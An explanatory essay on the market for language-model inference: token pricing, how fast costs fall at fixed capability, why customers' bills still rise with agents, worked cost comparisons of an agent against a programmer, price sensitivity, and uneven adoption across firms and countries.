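Most users of language models send text to a model that runs on somebody else's chips and pay for each token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how suppliers calculate the bill. Tokens the model writes typically cost about three times as much as tokens the customer sends, because the model has to write them one after another but can process the customer's text all at once. Customers also pay for the tokens the model uses to reason before answering. Suppliers discount text that a customer sends repeatedly, since they can store the processed version.

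In 2025, customers of the marketplace OpenRouter paid about $1 per million tokens sent and $2 to $4 per million written.

### How fast prices have fallen

The price decline is fastest when measured by the lowest cost of achieving a fixed result. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked this cost for Epoch AI on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

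The price in that example fell at an annual rate of roughly 80-fold, much faster than the average. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors match it.

Two other studies estimated token prices at a fixed level of model capability, and both found that prices fell more slowly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used sales on OpenRouter, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used the list prices of 86 suppliers.

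| Measure | Source | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score | Roodman and Bye | −92% |
| Price per token at fixed capability, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | −71% |
| List price per token at fixed capability | Zhu | −40% |
| Average price paid per token | Zhang and colleagues | −17% |
| List price of models already on sale | Zhu | −7% |

A customer gets the 13-fold saving only by accepting the same score every year and always switching to the cheapest model that reaches it, which few do. The other rows describe the market more broadly. In the last row, a customer who stays with one model saves almost nothing.

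Zhu's figure is also uncertain. Half of the decline occurred in two months, the index did not fall between January and July 2026, and other reasonable methods give figures from 29% to 59% a year. Zhu could not tell whether the price of a completed task fell, because the only counts of tokens per task date from the summer of 2026. Those counts cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest, too few to test Epoch AI's estimate.

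All the estimates that hold capability fixed depend on benchmarks. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check worked differently for newer models, as would happen if the questions had leaked into those models' training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated price fall by more than half under two of three methods. If cheap models have partly learned the tests, the price of useful work has fallen more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

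### Chips, algorithms and competition

*The Price of Progress* (2025) divides the fall in prices among better chips, better algorithms and competition. For open-weight models, chips lowered the price of reaching a given score about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms about threefold, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Together, they lowered it about fourfold. Zhu cites the same research as finding that prices fell five- to tenfold across the market, which leaves a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 for competition and anything else that affects closed models. This division is rough, since the 90% interval for algorithms alone runs from 1.5- to 6.8-fold on the science test.

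The figure for algorithms includes both smaller models and better serving software, which handles many customers' requests together, and the research does not separate the two. Small models matter a lot, since OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini account for about two-thirds of the largest monthly drop in Zhu's index.

Newer chips may also help more than their arithmetic speed implies. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a model also depends on memory and the links between chips, which a count of operations leaves out.

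Competition has mostly lowered prices through new models. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models, which many companies can host, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores. Closed models rarely changed price after launch, but that seems to have shifted in 2026. By March, four companies' best models were within 25 points of one another in user ratings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A model with a 25-point lead wins only about 54% of votes, so cost becomes a more important way to compete. In August, *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) described crashing token prices. Ramp, a business payments company, later reported a series of price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, its customers' average price per million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to $0.68.

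Some of the fall in prices may not last. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss and cover it with investors' money. If so, costs have fallen more slowly than prices.

### Why bills rise anyway

A customer's bill is the number of requests, times the tokens per request, times the price per token. Agents, which work through a job in many steps, push up the number of tokens. With each step, an agent typically sends the model a record of everything it has done so far. Suppose a firm's coding agent used 40,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and, on longer jobs, 100,000 in the autumn. At Ramp's prices, the cost per request would be

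40,000 × $1.15 / 1,000,000 = $0.046 in March

100,000 × $0.68 / 1,000,000 = $0.068 in the autumn

so it rises by almost half while the price of a token falls by 41%. The token counts are invented, but at these prices a request costs more whenever its token count grows by more than about 70%.

Most customers also move to better models, so they take the gain in efficiency as better performance rather than a lower price. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price per token as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a firm that upgraded got a better model but no saving. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model loses half its share of revenue on OpenRouter within about twelve weeks and 96% within a year, and that newer models from rival companies take four-fifths of what it loses.

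The choice of model can affect a bill more than years of falling prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that prices for input tokens ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million. Some firms have started making cheaper models the default to save money. Frontier models' share of the tokens in Ramp's data fell from 53% in August to 45%, and Ramp doubts that growing use will make up for the lower prices.

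### An agent against a programmer

The price of tokens says little about whether an agent saves money, because agents fail and people have to check their work. Suppose a programmer who costs $80 an hour needs four hours for a job, or $320. An agent uses 10 million tokens on the same job, which at Ramp's price costs $6.80. The programmer spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole job by hand if the agent has failed. Apart from the token price, these numbers are invented. With a success rate p, the expected cost is

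tokens + checking + (1 − p) × $320

| Case | Tokens | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | | | | $320 |
| Agent, 60% success | $7 | $40 | $128 | $175 |
| Same agent, tokens ten times cheaper | $1 | $40 | $128 | $169 |
| Better model, tokens five times dearer, 80% success | $34 | $40 | $64 | $138 |
| Agent, 40% success, two hours of checking | $7 | $160 | $192 | $359 |

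Making tokens ten times cheaper saves $6, much less than the $37 saved by paying five times as much for a better model. In the last case, the agent costs more than the programmer even though its tokens cost almost nothing.

The table assumes that the programmer notices every failure. If one failure in ten goes unnoticed, the agent with 60% success loses its advantage once each unnoticed failure costs about $4,000 to fix. Programmers will probably need to check agents' work for some time. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. The six included two of the best then available, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

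### Does price drive use?

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) examined what businesses do with Claude when they connect it to their own software. The most common tasks tended to cost more than rare ones. Appel and colleagues took this as a sign that businesses are not very sensitive to price, and concluded that they care more about what a model can do and what automating the task is worth.

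The comparison doesn't show how businesses would react to a change in price. Coding uses many tokens but is also very valuable, so it can be both expensive and popular even if customers are very sensitive to price. The most price-sensitive businesses may also have chosen a cheaper supplier, which would leave them out of Anthropic's data.

Zhang and colleagues found that among OpenRouter models with similar capabilities, a model priced 1% higher had about a 0.7% smaller share of use. A model one standard deviation more capable had about 15 times the share. The true response to price is probably stronger. Expensive models may have strengths that benchmarks miss, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Also, if a company lost only 0.7% of its sales for each 1% it added to the price, it could earn more by charging more.

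Demirer and colleagues had a cleaner test, because several companies often host the same model and change their prices from day to day. They found an elasticity just above 1. But customers can switch between hosts of the same model, so total use must respond less than this. They therefore doubt that lower prices increase total use enough, in the short run, to produce the Jevons paradox.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that overall demand responds weakly to price. But when some capable models became very cheap, developers built them into many more products, and total use of those models rose sharply.

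Both patterns make sense if customers have different kinds of work. For the programmer's job, tokens are $7 of a $175 cost, so the firm would hardly notice if their price doubled. But suppose a shop wants a model to label ten million product descriptions, at 1,000 tokens each, and the labels are worth $10,000 in total. At $1.15 per million tokens, the job costs $11,500 and isn't worth doing. At $0.68 it costs $6,800, and the shop goes from using no tokens to using ten billion.

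Actual customers differ in this way. In late 2025, customers working on search engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens sent, while those doing translation paid $0.17. Zhang and colleagues estimate that capability affects the choice of model more than five times as strongly in programming as in trivia. New products take time to build, so studies of daily or weekly prices miss some of the long-run response to price changes.

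### Who uses language models

Anyone with a bank card can buy tokens at the list price, but large firms are far more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports on a US Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, in which 18% of American firms used AI in at least one part of the business. Firms expected that share to reach 22% within six months. The firms using AI employed 32% of workers, so on average they had about twice as many staff as other firms. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% used AI. But 57% of all firms using AI had introduced it in no more than three parts of the business, such as sales.

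Fixed costs explain this difference better than token prices do, as was the case for computer vision. Token prices can't explain much of it, because small firms can pay the same list prices as large ones. Suppose connecting the agent in the worked example to a firm's systems costs $50,000. At a saving of $145 per job, the firm needs about 344 jobs to recover the money. That takes about four months for a company with a thousand such jobs a year and almost seven years for one with fifty. A small firm can avoid most of the fixed cost by using an ordinary chatbot, but its staff have to move the work in and out by hand.

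Differences between countries are larger still. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use in August 2025 by its share of the world's working-age population. A value of 1 means average use per working-age person.

| Country | Use relative to population |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Australia | 4.1 |
| South Korea | 3.7 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
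| Nigeria | 0.20 |

People of working age in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much per person as those in Nigeria. The data include free accounts, so the gap would probably remain even if nobody had to pay. Income, internet access, language and the kinds of jobs people do could all contribute. Programming made up more than half of use in India and about a third worldwide, while education and science made up a larger share in countries with heavy use. These figures cover only one company's product, and people in poorer countries may prefer a competitor's, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of the gap than to its size.

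### What users have gained

The best-known evidence that AI can improve work comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant helped them solve 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most, which narrowed the gap between workers at that company. The best workers became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

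In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them faster. The sample is small and the tools dated from early 2025, but the result is a reason not to rely on users' own estimates of the time they save.

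The largest null result is from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and linked their answers to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average, but chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or recorded hours. The data ruled out effects larger than 1%. Employers may have kept the gain, or workers may have spent the time on other tasks.

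All three studies tested models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the null results may not hold for current agents. The studies also don't show whether firms that use AI become more profitable. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, did look at profits, but for pricing software rather than language models in general. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt the software, and adopters then grew faster and became more profitable. Adams and colleagues identified adopters by their job advertisements, and firms that expect to grow advertise more jobs of every kind, which could explain part of the result.

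### Do the biggest buyers gain more?

So far, cheap access has spread the ability to use AI much more evenly than its actual use. How much the biggest buyers gain from extra inference depends on whether a task has a natural end. If an automatic test can check whether the agent has done the programmer's job correctly, the firm can let the agent try again after each failure. With a 60% chance of success each time, it needs about 1.7 attempts on average, which cost $11 in total. A firm with a thousand times the budget has no reason to spend more on that job, since the software already works. It gains more in total only if it has more jobs to hand over. In practice, an agent may repeat the same mistake, in which case further attempts help less and a better model helps more.

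A search for flaws in a competitor's software, or for a slightly better trading strategy, is never finished, so a firm that can pay for a million attempts keeps its advantage over one that can pay for a thousand, however cheap tokens become. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon be running if they use cheap models. Whoever can pay for a large share of them will benefit most in such contests.

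Large buyers may also pay less per token. List prices exclude privately negotiated discounts, and Zhu could not tell whether those had grown or shrunk. If the discounts are substantial, small firms pay more per token as well as having a higher fixed cost per job.
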